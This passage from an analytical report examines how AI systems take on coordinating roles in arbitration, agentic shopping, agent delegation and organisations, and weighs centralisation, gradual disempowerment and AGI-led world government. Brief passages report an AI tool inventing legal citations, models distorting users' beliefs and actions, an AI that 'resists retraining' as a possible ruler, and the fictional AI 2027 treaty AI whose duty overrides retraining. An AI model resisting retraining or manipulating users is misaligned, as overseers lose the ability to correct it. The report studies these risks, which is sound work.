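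Parties have been slow to use the AI Arbitrator. It had produced no award by March 2026, partly because both sides must consent, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association now reports "early results" of 20–25% faster resolution and savings of at least 35%, but doesn't say how many cases these figures are based on.

Courts can annul an award if the arbitrator delegates too much to AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes the first publicly reported annulment of this kind, in a case unrelated to the American system. A clinic in Quebec had claimed 1.225 million Canadian dollars from a health authority, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim because it was too late. None of the legal authorities cited in the award existed, including three court decisions and a scholarly article. The arbitrator told a trade journal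 that he had written the reasoning himself, then asked an AI tool to add supporting sources, which he did not check. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court concluded that he had improperly delegated his power to decide. It annulled the award and ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator. The court said arbitrators may use AI to assist them but must not let it drive the decision.

The court could infer the delegation only because the tool had made obvious mistakes. If the sources had been real and relevant, the clinic would probably have had no evidence of it, even if the arbitrator had relied on the tool far more heavily. Excessive delegation will be harder to catch this way as the tools improve.

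The law still limits fully automated arbitration awards. In France, only a natural person may act as an arbitrator, according to Mayer Brown. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the law professor Amy Schmitz doubts US courts would enforce an award that no human had signed off on.

### Agents that buy and bargain

An AI agent that shops for someone has to deal with thousands of shops, so technology companies have published common protocols, or agreed formats for messages between agents and sellers. Agentic AI Foundation's *How does agentic commerce work* describes the two main protocols for shopping. Google and Shopify developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with several large retailers, and OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in 2025.

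PPC Land describes an agent's UCP purchase at a demonstration flower shop. The shop publishes a list of what its checkout can do. The agent orders a $35 bouquet and includes a unique code so that a repeated message doesn't create a second order. It then enters a discount code, and the shop returns a new total of $31.50. The shop has set both the price and the discount, so the two do not haggle. The shop also remains the "merchant of record", the business legally responsible for the sale.

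Prompted's *The Merchants are Trying to Tell You* distinguishes three layers in Google's system: A2A lets agents communicate, AP2 establishes that an agent has authority to pay, and UCP handles the purchase. Under AP2, a shopper can approve a full basket, which is execution under approval. The shopper can also sign instructions in advance, such as to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale if they cost less than a set amount. In that case, the agent decides when and what to buy within the shopper's limits.

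Some companies have let software negotiate for them. In a 2021 pilot, Walmart's Canadian business used a chatbot to negotiate with 89 suppliers over matters such as discounts and payment terms, and it reached agreement with 64% of them, Harvard Business Review reported in 2022. Walmart's buyers had set limits in advance on what the chatbot could agree to.

Consumers have shown less interest. OpenAI's Instant Checkout let people complete purchases inside ChatGPT, but use stayed low from its debut until OpenAI discontinued it, according to Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce*. In March 2026 OpenAI narrowed its protocol to helping people find products, which left merchants more room to run their own checkouts. Schmitter would call this spillback, because a system that had been carrying out purchases went back to giving advice. OpenAI seems to have lost little by retreating. Google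 is expanding instead and has opened waiting lists for hotels and food businesses that want to use UCP.

### How one agent delegates to another

Inside organisations, AI systems increasingly delegate work to other AI systems. In a typical arrangement, one agent, often called an orchestrator, divides a job among several others and combines their results. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a framework for how such delegation should work. According to the paper, today's systems mostly follow fixed rules of thumb instead. Under the proposed framework, whoever delegates a task also passes on authority and responsibility for it.

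Suppose a hospital asks an agent to restock its operating theatres. The agent first splits the job into pieces. Tomašev and colleagues recommend "contract-first decomposition", in which the agent delegates a piece only if someone can check the result precisely, and otherwise splits it again. "Find a good glove supplier" is too vague to check, so the agent might split off "List the certified suppliers that can deliver 10,000 pairs by Friday, with prices", which is much easier to check.

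The agent then assigns each piece. It could consult a central register of agents and their past performance, but Tomašev and colleagues doubt this would work on a large scale. They prefer decentralised markets in which agents and people bid for tasks. The customer and the worker would agree on a contract that sets out how to verify the work, what penalties apply, and what compensation the worker gets if the customer cancels. The contract would also specify how much freedom the worker has. An agent might have to follow exact instructions, or it might be free to set its own sub-goals and delegate parts of the task.

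Before the work begins, both sides also agree on how to monitor it, including how often the worker reports and whether a third party inspects the data. If a supplier's website fails or an agent runs over budget, stops responding or fails a check, the delegating agent can give the task to another agent partway through. It should be more cautious with steps that nobody can undo, which may include paying for an order, than with reversible steps such as drafting one.

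Responsibility is easier to lose in a chain of agents than in a conventional firm. A hospital purchasing manager who sends an assistant to buy gloves is still responsible for the purchase. If the hospital's agent delegates to a second agent, which delegates to a third, each may follow its instructions correctly and still produce a result the hospital didn't want. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without questioning them. They argue that for current models this range includes nearly any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through every agent in the chain.

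If each handover preserves the original intention with probability $r$, $n$ handovers preserve it with probability $r^n$. With an invented value of 0.95 for $r$, five handovers keep the intention intact 77% of the time and ten only 60%. If agents stopped to ask about half of the misunderstandings and got them corrected, the figure for ten would rise to 78%. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to do this, and call it "dynamic cognitive friction". Stopping to ask would slow the system, so a customer who cares most about speed has a reason to turn this feature off.

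Checking also takes time and money, and a small enough task isn't worth a negotiated contract and a separate inspection. Tomašev and colleagues accept skipping the full procedure for short, routine and unimportant tasks. That is reasonable for any single task, but a thousand unchecked orders of 50 euros add up to 50,000 euros and, as with Odum's marshes, nobody has considered the total.

Human approval has a similar limit. Management researchers use "span of control" for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, and Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to people who oversee AI agents. Someone who must approve 400 actions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. At that speed, the difference between an AI system that acts with human approval and one that decides for itself may be mostly formal.

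AI systems also assign work to people. Ride-hailing and logistics companies use software that allocates jobs, puts them in order and sets the standards by which the company judges workers. This is the clearest decision role described here, because no manager approves each trip before a driver gets it. The company can change the software at any time, but a driver who objects to an allocation usually has much less power. Tomašev and colleagues cite research that links such systems to worse jobs, stress and health risks.

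### Does delegation grow with use?

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks for permission before it changes files or runs commands, but users can let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users did this in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had apparently stopped approving each step and instead watched the work as it happened, intervening when they saw trouble. This complicates the prediction from Aghion and Tirole's model that a principal checks a good agent less. Intervening during the work suits programmers, who can read the changes and restore the old version, but it would work less well for a payment or a legal ruling.

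The increase may overstate how much any one person's habits change, because people who dislike handing over control may stop using the tool. The same problem affects a survey of arbitration professionals reported in the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026). Regular users of AI trusted it more than others did, but this may be because using AI builds trust or because people who already trust it use it more.

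Even if the whole increase is real, it is an increase in depth rather than scope, because programmers gave the agent more freedom in a task it already had. The study did not test for spillover into other tasks.

A second Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), examined whether people hand over personal judgement. It used an automated classifier on 1.5 million conversations with Claude to look for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The classifier found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, and for distorted actions in about one in 6,000. An example of a distorted action is sending a message that the AI wrote on a sensitive personal matter. Such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. People tended to rate these conversations more favourably than others, at least at the time.

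The study measured potential for harm in single conversations, usually without evidence of what people did afterwards. These users were also not coordinating with anyone. Still, someone who sends a chatbot's message unchanged has come close to letting it decide whether to end a relationship, even though nobody appointed it to make that decision.

### Are the roles joining up?

The deployments described here are much more separate than the tasks of the hospitals' system:

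| Area | What the system does | Who can overrule it | How its role has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian procurement | Planned work on documents and bids | Officials | From chatbot to "minister", but still without evaluating tenders |
| Arbitration | Drafts awards | The arbitrator, then a court | From construction to other commercial disputes |
| Online shopping | Finds goods and, in some cases, buys them | The shopper or the shop | Google is expanding; OpenAI withdrew from checkout |
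| Teams of agents | Splits and assigns work | The user or the company | Experienced users approve fewer steps in advance |
| Ride-hailing and logistics | Allocates jobs to workers | The company | Long established in these industries |

No system in the table works in more than one of these areas. Where roles have grown, they have stayed within a single area, and mostly grew because the operator chose to offer more. Participants can still leave fairly easily, except perhaps drivers who depend on one company for their income.

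The main thing that connects different kinds of work is the protocols. The A2A protocol that lets a shopping agent contact a shop can also let an orchestrator contact another agent. But a shared format for messages is closer to a weights-and-measures office than to a government, since it doesn't determine who gets the contract or the last crate of drugs. (The same company's model may of course operate behind several protocols, which is a separate route to concentration.)

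Public evidence probably misses some of the connections between systems. Governments, arbitration bodies and retailers announce what they launch, but a company that connects its scheduling, purchasing and complaints systems has little reason to tell anyone. Unlike the five hospitals, it also doesn't need agreement from other organisations.

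## Would spillover be stronger or weaker with AI systems?

The European Coal and Steel Community also began with one narrow job, so the fact that AI systems are separate today doesn't show how they will develop. European governments moved from one shared task to the next under pressure from links between tasks, from groups with something to gain, and from the central institutions' own staff. Whether organisations that use AI would face the same pressures matters more than how separate their systems are now.

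### The slow stage next door

Suppose one clerk takes ten hours to draft a hospital's monthly drug order, and another then takes ten hours to check it. If an AI system cuts the drafting to one hour, the total falls from 20 hours to 11, ten of which are spent on checking. Faster drafting could save at most one more hour, so anyone who wants the order out sooner will try to speed up the checking.

The effect is larger if orders arrive continuously. In the ten hours that the second clerk needs to check one order, the system can draft ten. Nine pile up on her desk, and the hospital completes no more orders than before until checking gets faster too.

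The pressure grows as AI takes over more stages. Suppose a job has five ten-hour stages, and AI could cut each to one hour. Automating the first stage shortens the job from 50 hours to 41, or by 18%. Once four stages are automated, the job takes 14 hours, and automating the fifth would shorten it by 64%. A manager who cares about speed therefore has far more reason to automate the last stage than the first, even though each saves the same nine hours of wages. The last stage will often be checking or approval, because people are most reluctant to give that up.

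The hospital can respond in other ways. For example, its first clerk now has little to draft, so if she can also check, the two clerks can split the checking and finish it in five hours. The order then takes six hours instead of 11, the same as if an AI system had halved the checking time.

A bottleneck also explains only why AI might take over more of the same piece of work, not why a system that orders drugs would start to settle disputes. Pressure to cross into another area is more likely to come from shared records and the work of vetting an unfamiliar system. Tomašev and colleagues note that an AI agent with a task can do it alone, pass it to a sub-agent with known abilities, use a trusted outside agent, or try an unfamiliar one, and that these options differ in cost and risk. A hospital faces a similar choice. The system that already draws up the rota needs less vetting than a rival,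 so it has an advantage when the hospital wants help with something else. But Tomašev and colleagues also note that people quickly withdraw trust in automation after an unexpected error. After one badly wrong drug order, the hospital could stop using the system for the rota as well.

Functional spillover is probably stronger with AI than it was among European states, at least within one chain of work. Governments put up with mismatched transport rules for decades, but a hospital would notice a backlog of unchecked orders within days. We don't know whether the same pressure would make AI systems spread from one area into another.

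### A case for central control

A bottleneck creates a reason to automate the next stage, but it doesn't determine who should control the work. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI makes it efficient to centralise more control. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 objection to central planning. He argued that no planner could gather the knowledge an economy depends on, such as which lorry is half empty or which shop has surplus stock, because it is scattered among the people on the spot.

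Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the managers of two of its cafés. The parties first agree whether the headquarters or the managers will own the cafés. Each party then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds according to how much each adds to the possible combinations of partners. A manager who owns her café has more reason to make the effort, because she would keep some of the benefit even if she fell out with the headquarters.

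Two numbers decide which arrangement produces more in total. The first, $\lambda$, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when the headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, $\alpha$, is the share of that effort's value (before any gain from coordination) that the manager could realise alone. Central ownership multiplies one part of her reward by $\lambda$, while local ownership gives her a fallback that depends on $\alpha$. Under the model's rule for dividing the proceeds, central ownership is sure to do better if

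$$\frac{\lambda}{6} > \frac{1}{6} + \frac{\alpha}{2}, \quad \text{or} \quad \lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

If a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone ($\alpha = 0.2$), coordination would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

This condition applies only if the manager's knowledge can be transferred. If it stays in her head, the ovens are useless without her. Taking them away weakens her incentives without improving anyone else's, so local ownership does better, as Hayek thought. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI turns much of this knowledge into records that a headquarters can copy. For example, software can learn from transcripts of skilled employees at work, and Walmart's headquarters can learn things from sales data that once only a shopkeeper knew.

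Attention was the other obstacle to central control. A headquarters that can keep track of only $K$ of its $N$ local operations gains from coordinating only those. If the managers are alike, central ownership is then sure to do better when

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

For the five hospitals, again with $\alpha = 0.2$, a centre that could keep track of two of them would need $\lambda$ to be above 3.25. If it could keep track of all five, the threshold would fall to 1.3, even though the hospitals would be no less capable.

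Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They see early signs in American retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to bake and which varieties to promote. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. The four largest retailers' share of the sector rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

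These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they mostly involve older technology, and retail concentration has other causes too, such as mergers. The cases also come from inside firms, where headquarters can order a shop manager to comply, whereas the hospitals would have to agree.

The most important assumption for the hospitals is that local managers can work with the headquarters but never directly with each other. This rules out the kind of cooperation without a centre that Mitrany wanted. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig defend central coordination partly because it needs fewer connections. Five hospitals need only 5 links to a centre, but 20 if each reports separately to every other. Maintaining the extra links was a serious obstacle when people had to make the calls, but it is a much smaller one when software exchanges the messages. If the hospitals could share surgeons by exchanging data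 directly, they would get much of the benefit of coordination without giving anyone control of their operating theatres.

Someone who agrees with Hayek could also reply that much local knowledge will stay local. A nurse may notice from a colleague's voice that he is too tired for another shift, and no database contains that. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still read some such signals better than machines do, and that machines have little data to learn from in rare cases. They also accept that some decisions have to happen faster than a distant centre can respond, and that the law may reserve others for people. They expect people's advantages in reading signals and handling rare cases to shrink as AI improves.

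Better AI would not remove every obstacle, though. Employees who suspect that the centre will use their recorded knowledge to replace them have good reason to record as little as possible. Local managers may also be able to do without headquarters if its knowledge becomes easy to copy, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge. They still expect control to move to the centre where operations depend heavily on each other, as they do once the hospitals share surgeons.

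The model is therefore a good reason to expect functional pressure to favour a common centre when work is tightly connected. But it compares only total output under two arrangements, so it can't show that the participants would agree to the change or could hold the centre to account afterwards.

### Who would push for more?

European firms that wanted common rules had to persuade governments to make them, but an AI vendor can often sell the next task directly to the customer. Vendors have strong reasons to do so. The London think tank Chatham House cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, and those companies need paying work for their computers.

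Vendors also lobby. According to Chatham House, the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025. But lobbying against rules on transparency or testing helps vendors mainly by weakening the forces that might restrain them. Companies that do this are not asking governments to give an AI system authority over anyone.

People inside organisations can also push for more use. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an American official who won't accept work from staff unless they have run it through AI at least once, because the official wants them to learn a new skill. Lindberg expected European committees to change officials' habits through years of regular contact, whereas a manager can change a team's habits with one instruction.

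The people who stand to lose will resist, and some are well placed to do so. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, local managers lose control. A café chain can overrule its local managers, but each hospital's director has to agree to any new step and will probably ask the purchasing manager for advice.

Vendors are also rivals, which weakens any push towards a single centre. European companies that wanted a single market all wanted the same institutions to create it, whereas each AI company wants customers to automate more using its own products. In August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to an internal portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). If the Pentagon uses AI for more tasks, each of the three companies gains only if it wins some of that work.

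Political spillover is therefore probably stronger in one respect, since the groups that want AI to do more are rich and can often get their way without a change in the law. It is unknown whether this would bring the tasks together under one system.

### Who drafts the options?

The European Commission cultivated integration partly by writing the proposals that governments discussed. An AI system that drafts options for managers is in a similar position. Suppose the hospitals ask their system how to deal with late deliveries, and it suggests that they let it place the orders, hire a purchasing agent or change suppliers. The hospitals can choose freely from this list but never consider keeping spare stock, which would have solved the problem without sharing anything else. This can happen even if the system isn't seeking more control, because its training may have included few examples of hospitals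 that kept spare stock.

Park's experiments on alignment training suggest how strongly a vendor can shape such advice. In one scenario, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. It can keep producing and monitor the problem, or stop and look for the source. Park then added shareholder pressure, a threat of bankruptcy or strong competition. In 67% of cases across all the scenarios, Llama without alignment training reversed a recommendation that had at first fitted the vendor's values. The figure was 9% for the trained version, 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

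Park also had the two versions of Llama rank the competing demands of five groups in business decisions such as cutting costs. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings. After the training, it did so in 28%, and the share of rankings that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%. A company that installed the trained version would also get its different priorities, and probably nobody would tell the company's managers.

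Park concludes that better prompts can't solve this problem. The experiments support a narrower claim, because Park tried only simple prompts with three kinds of pressure, on small models that newer ones have overtaken. Many customers would also want a model that refuses to be talked into selling contaminated food. More importantly, cultivated spillover would require models to recommend giving AI more to do, which Park did not test.

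Customers may not know which vendor's training they are relying on, whereas national governments knew when a proposal came from the Commission and could allow for its interests. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. One of its examples is Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

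However, vendors sometimes resist a customer's attempt to extend their system's role. Anthropic insisted on contract terms that would keep the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

A vendor that shapes the advice given inside thousands of organisations probably has stronger means of cultivating spillover than the Commission had. But it is not known which way AI systems actually steer those organisations' choices.

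### Steps without ratification

AI systems can take on new tasks with less formal approval than a treaty body needs. Every national parliament had to ratify a European treaty, and one parliament was enough to stop the European Defence Community. A company that wants its AI system to do something new may need only a new contract, a software update or a change of settings. Perhaps nobody would have to defend the new role in public.

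Spillover with AI systems may not need a new institution. Officials who understood coal could not have run an asylum system, so each new European task required new experts and often a new body. A general-purpose model can work in many fields. Airbnb told the House committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to IANS, one version powers an assistant for guests and hosts, while another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Using one model for many tasks removes one practical reason for the spill-around that Schmitter saw in Europe, where some new tasks went to separate bodies.

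The same informality makes steps easier to reverse. EU governments can change a treaty only if they all agree, but a company can cancel a software contract alone. It can also use many models so that no supplier becomes too important. DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operation for each. IANS points out that a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it after the developer changes the terms for newer versions.

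Governments are also trying to avoid dependence on foreign AI. The two chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Chatham House thinks US-China rivalry makes enforceable agreements on AI politically impossible for now. A single global AI authority therefore looks unlikely to grow out of voluntary cooperation soon.

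Governments can reject a foreign supplier and still want AI, though. The American chairs want companies to use American models instead, which could still concentrate power within the United States. Many poorer countries have no advanced models of their own and depend on one of the two powers for the technology. Chatham House reports that they often care more about getting access than about writing their own rules. If their competitors use AI anyway, countries that stay out can't return to the situation they were in before, which is the problem Gruber thought Italy faced over exchange rates.

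### Changing suppliers and working without AI

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarised the House chairs' report as warning that removing Chinese models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the report's foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs draw that lesson from telecoms equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. But they write that replacing AI models "can take months of work".

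The chairs argue more convincingly that AI models are harder to find than equipment, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. Once a company has found a model, replacing it seems much easier. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but said it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately.

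The Pentagon has tested this. In February 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which meant removing Claude from its systems, including Maven, a platform run by the software company Palantir that the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. The South Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was part of several systems. By September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

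The change took about eight months, whereas Britain needed three and a half years after its referendum just to leave the EU. Few customers have the Pentagon's money or can put as much pressure on their contractors, so others might take longer. Michael also said it had been a mistake to rely on only one model, whoever made it, and the Pentagon now uses several suppliers.

The Pentagon kept using AI, however, and replaced one company's models with those of other companies. Competition made that switch possible, but it helps much less when an organisation wants to return the work to people. It also does little for a hospital that wants to leave the shared rota, because the hospital would lose the shared surgeons whichever company's software the other four use.

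Going back to human work is harder if people have lost the skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had started to use such software. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors had done without it in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the software arrived (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648).

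If the software caused this drop, regular use made the doctors worse at working alone within months. But Budzyń and colleagues used existing records and did not assign doctors or patients at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that a change in the mix of patients, the season or some other trend could also explain the drop. It found no other study that measured skill loss directly.

A Norwegian trial points the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after it was gone. They counted how often a doctor found a polyp (any growth, whether or not it was an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres:

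| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the software. Once it was removed, neither they nor the experienced doctors differed significantly from where they had started, after allowing for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, which makes it more convincing than a search through old records. But the trial involved few doctors, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

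The doctors in both studies had already learned to work without AI. The Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and some had done more than 1,000. Athens's allies lost their naval skills more completely, because they had no reason to train new crews. A hospital that dismisses its scheduler and never trains another loses the skill in the same way, even if the old scheduler still remembers the job.

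So far, changing AI suppliers is much easier than leaving the euro or the EU. It is not known how hard it would be to work without AI, but it will probably get harder as the people who learned their jobs before AI retire.

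## Who would hold the power if AI coordination kept growing?

Suppose the hospitals' last scheduler has retired and they can no longer work without their system. One way to find out who governs them is to ask who could change its rule for sharing out a scarce drug if the hospitals objected. There are four possible answers:

| Who holds the power | How they control the rule | How they got there |
|---|---|---|
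| The AI system | It keeps applying the rule and resists retraining | People relied on its advice until they could no longer check it |
| The company that trains it | It changes the rule in an update | Customers had no good alternative |
| The state that controls the company | It orders the company to change the rule | It used laws, contracts or force |
| Nobody | Nobody can change it, because a hospital that ignores it loses its place in the shared pool | Each hospital adapted to what the others did |

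The hospitals could have the same formal rights in every row. They would still sign the contracts, and their directors would still have formal authority over the final decisions.

### Losing influence with nobody in charge

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a version of the last row, which they called gradual disempowerment. They start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and a song spreads only if people like it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the argument but summarises its main parts, which fit together roughly like this:

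1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at more and more work. Companies that refuse to use it lose to those that do.
2. People lose their jobs and their part in economic decisions, so the economy depends less on them.
3. AI produces more of the culture, and some of it may exploit human weaknesses.
4. Governments rely on AI to run the state. They may become more effective while giving citizens fewer ways to take part.
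5. Each loss makes the others harder to resist, until people can no longer reverse them.

Tax revenue shows how workers can lose political influence when their economic role shrinks. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue from wages. A strike by half the workforce would cost it 40% of its income, so it has to take the strikers' demands seriously. If AI companies later pay most of the tax and wages supply only 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%. Workers would still have the vote and the right to strike, but the government would have much less reason to fear them. If workers also get their news from AI systems, they may find it harder to organise against the companies that run those systems.

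None of this requires a central authority. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. A thousand rival AI systems could produce it, much as the separate choices of many travellers closed the railway to Ithaca. Gradual disempowerment therefore does not meet the fourth of the five conditions, but it could still be worse for accountability than a central authority, because citizens would have no ruler whose resignation they could demand.

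### Would people push back?

Jedlička objects that in such accounts every change strengthens the next, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In real history, people who expect a technology to harm them organise against it, and their opponents organise in turn. The history of European integration supports his objection, since voters who had ignored integration for decades became a serious obstacle once it affected matters they cared about.

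But people need leverage as well as anger to resist. In the tax example, a strike threatens 40% of the government's income if workers act early, but only 5% if they wait. Early on, however, the losses are small and the benefits of AI are obvious, so fewer people will see a reason to strike. Whether opposition succeeds probably depends on whether it forms before people lose most of their economic importance.

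*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, is more optimistic, suggesting that people could deal with such problems as they emerge, whereas a warning of an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup might come too late. The essay rates gradual disempowerment as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. That ratio is a personal guess, but it shows that people who worry about AI disagree about which danger is most pressing.

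The essay also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned AI might govern better. But Follesdal and Hix's point about the benevolent ruler applies too, because people who had handed over their decisions might be unable to correct the AI's mistakes.

In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replied that it might not be enough for everyone to have a personal AI that faithfully represented their interests. If several neighbouring communities were in an arms race and each had a brilliant and loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might rush to make binding threats before the others could and leave everyone worse off. The co-author was unsure which would happen and thought it depended on whether collective problems get easier or harder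 as everyone gets smarter.

### One centre, many possible rulers

A singleton is a world in which a single agency has the last word, the opposite extreme from a world with nobody in charge. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says this agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The EU falls far short of this even within Europe, since it could not stop Britain from leaving.

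A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could leave people free to pursue very different aims, as a liberal state does. Bostrom also counts as a singleton a moral code that is self-enforcing because its followers treat each other better than they treat outsiders.

An invented example shows how such a code could spread. Suppose each follower gives up 2 units of benefit a year and gains $10x$, where $x$ is the share of other people who follow the code. Joining is worthwhile only if $10x > 2$, so the code dies out below 20% and spreads to everyone above it. Once everyone follows it, a person who stops loses a net 8 units. The code can govern without anyone in office, and no one can repeal it alone. If AI agents someday refused to trade with any agent that rejected certain rulings, those rulings might spread in the same way. Bostrom would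 count such a code as a singleton only if it directed behaviour across the world, and today's shopping protocols are nowhere near doing that.

Bostrom thought a singleton could prevent arms races and other disasters that separate states cannot. But a bad singleton would have no rivals to overtake it, and its subjects would have nowhere else to go. He thought one would more likely than not form eventually, partly because people have organised in ever larger groups, from bands to nation states. That trend is weak evidence that a singleton would form through voluntary cooperation, since conquest produced many of the larger groups.

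He writes that a singleton might form if one agency gained a decisive technological lead, or if support for a common authority grew as people came to see global problems as urgent. The second way is gradual, but its supporters would know what they were building, as the delegates who wrote the American constitution did.

### The first project to get far ahead

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar examine the first way in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which they describe as work in progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. The first project to build it has to decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI then helps to develop far more capable systems very quickly, the project might be able to disarm every army and stop anyone else from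 catching up. Its board would in effect be a world government, even if it chose to give the power away.

The argument depends on how fast AI improves and for how long, and on how far the project can manage without outsiders. Suppose, as a simplification, that capability on some scale doubles every $D$ months. A project that is $L$ months ahead is then

$$2^{L/D}$$

times as capable as its nearest rival. With a lead of three months, that is about 1.2 times if capability doubles once a year, 8 times if it doubles every month and 64 times if it doubles twice a month. The same lead could be a minor commercial advantage or a military one.

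MacAskill and Hadshar think a state or a group of states is more likely to end up ruling than a private company, because a company's own government has far more force and could take it over. A project run by a government would have no such superior, though other countries could still threaten war or withhold the parts needed to make advanced chips unless they were given access to the AI. If a company did win, power might fall to its chief executive or its largest shareholders. Partly for this reason, they tentatively favour a project run by several democracies on temporary terms.

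This route to central power doesn't depend on spillover or on exit being difficult. No one gives the project the right to govern, and most of the world might learn of its power only after it was too late to object. Small voluntary steps could still help fund the project, as Greek cities' payments to Athens helped fund its fleet. A hospital may get good value from an AI subscription without considering what the company will do with the combined income from millions of customers.

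### A treaty run by an AI

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, governments do hand power to a common centre voluntarily. By 2028 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, both have AIs that surpass people in every field, and their countries are close to war. In one of the scenario's two endings, the crisis ends like this:

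1. Leaders on both sides rely on their AIs for advice, including advice on how to negotiate with each other.
2. The two AIs propose a peace treaty. They will jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose duty to enforce the treaty overrides any later order or attempt to retrain it.
3. Both countries start to make chips that can run only AIs that comply with the treaty. They replace their old chips gradually and at the same pace, so neither gains by backing out halfway.
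4. Once most of the chips in both countries are new, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war at home.

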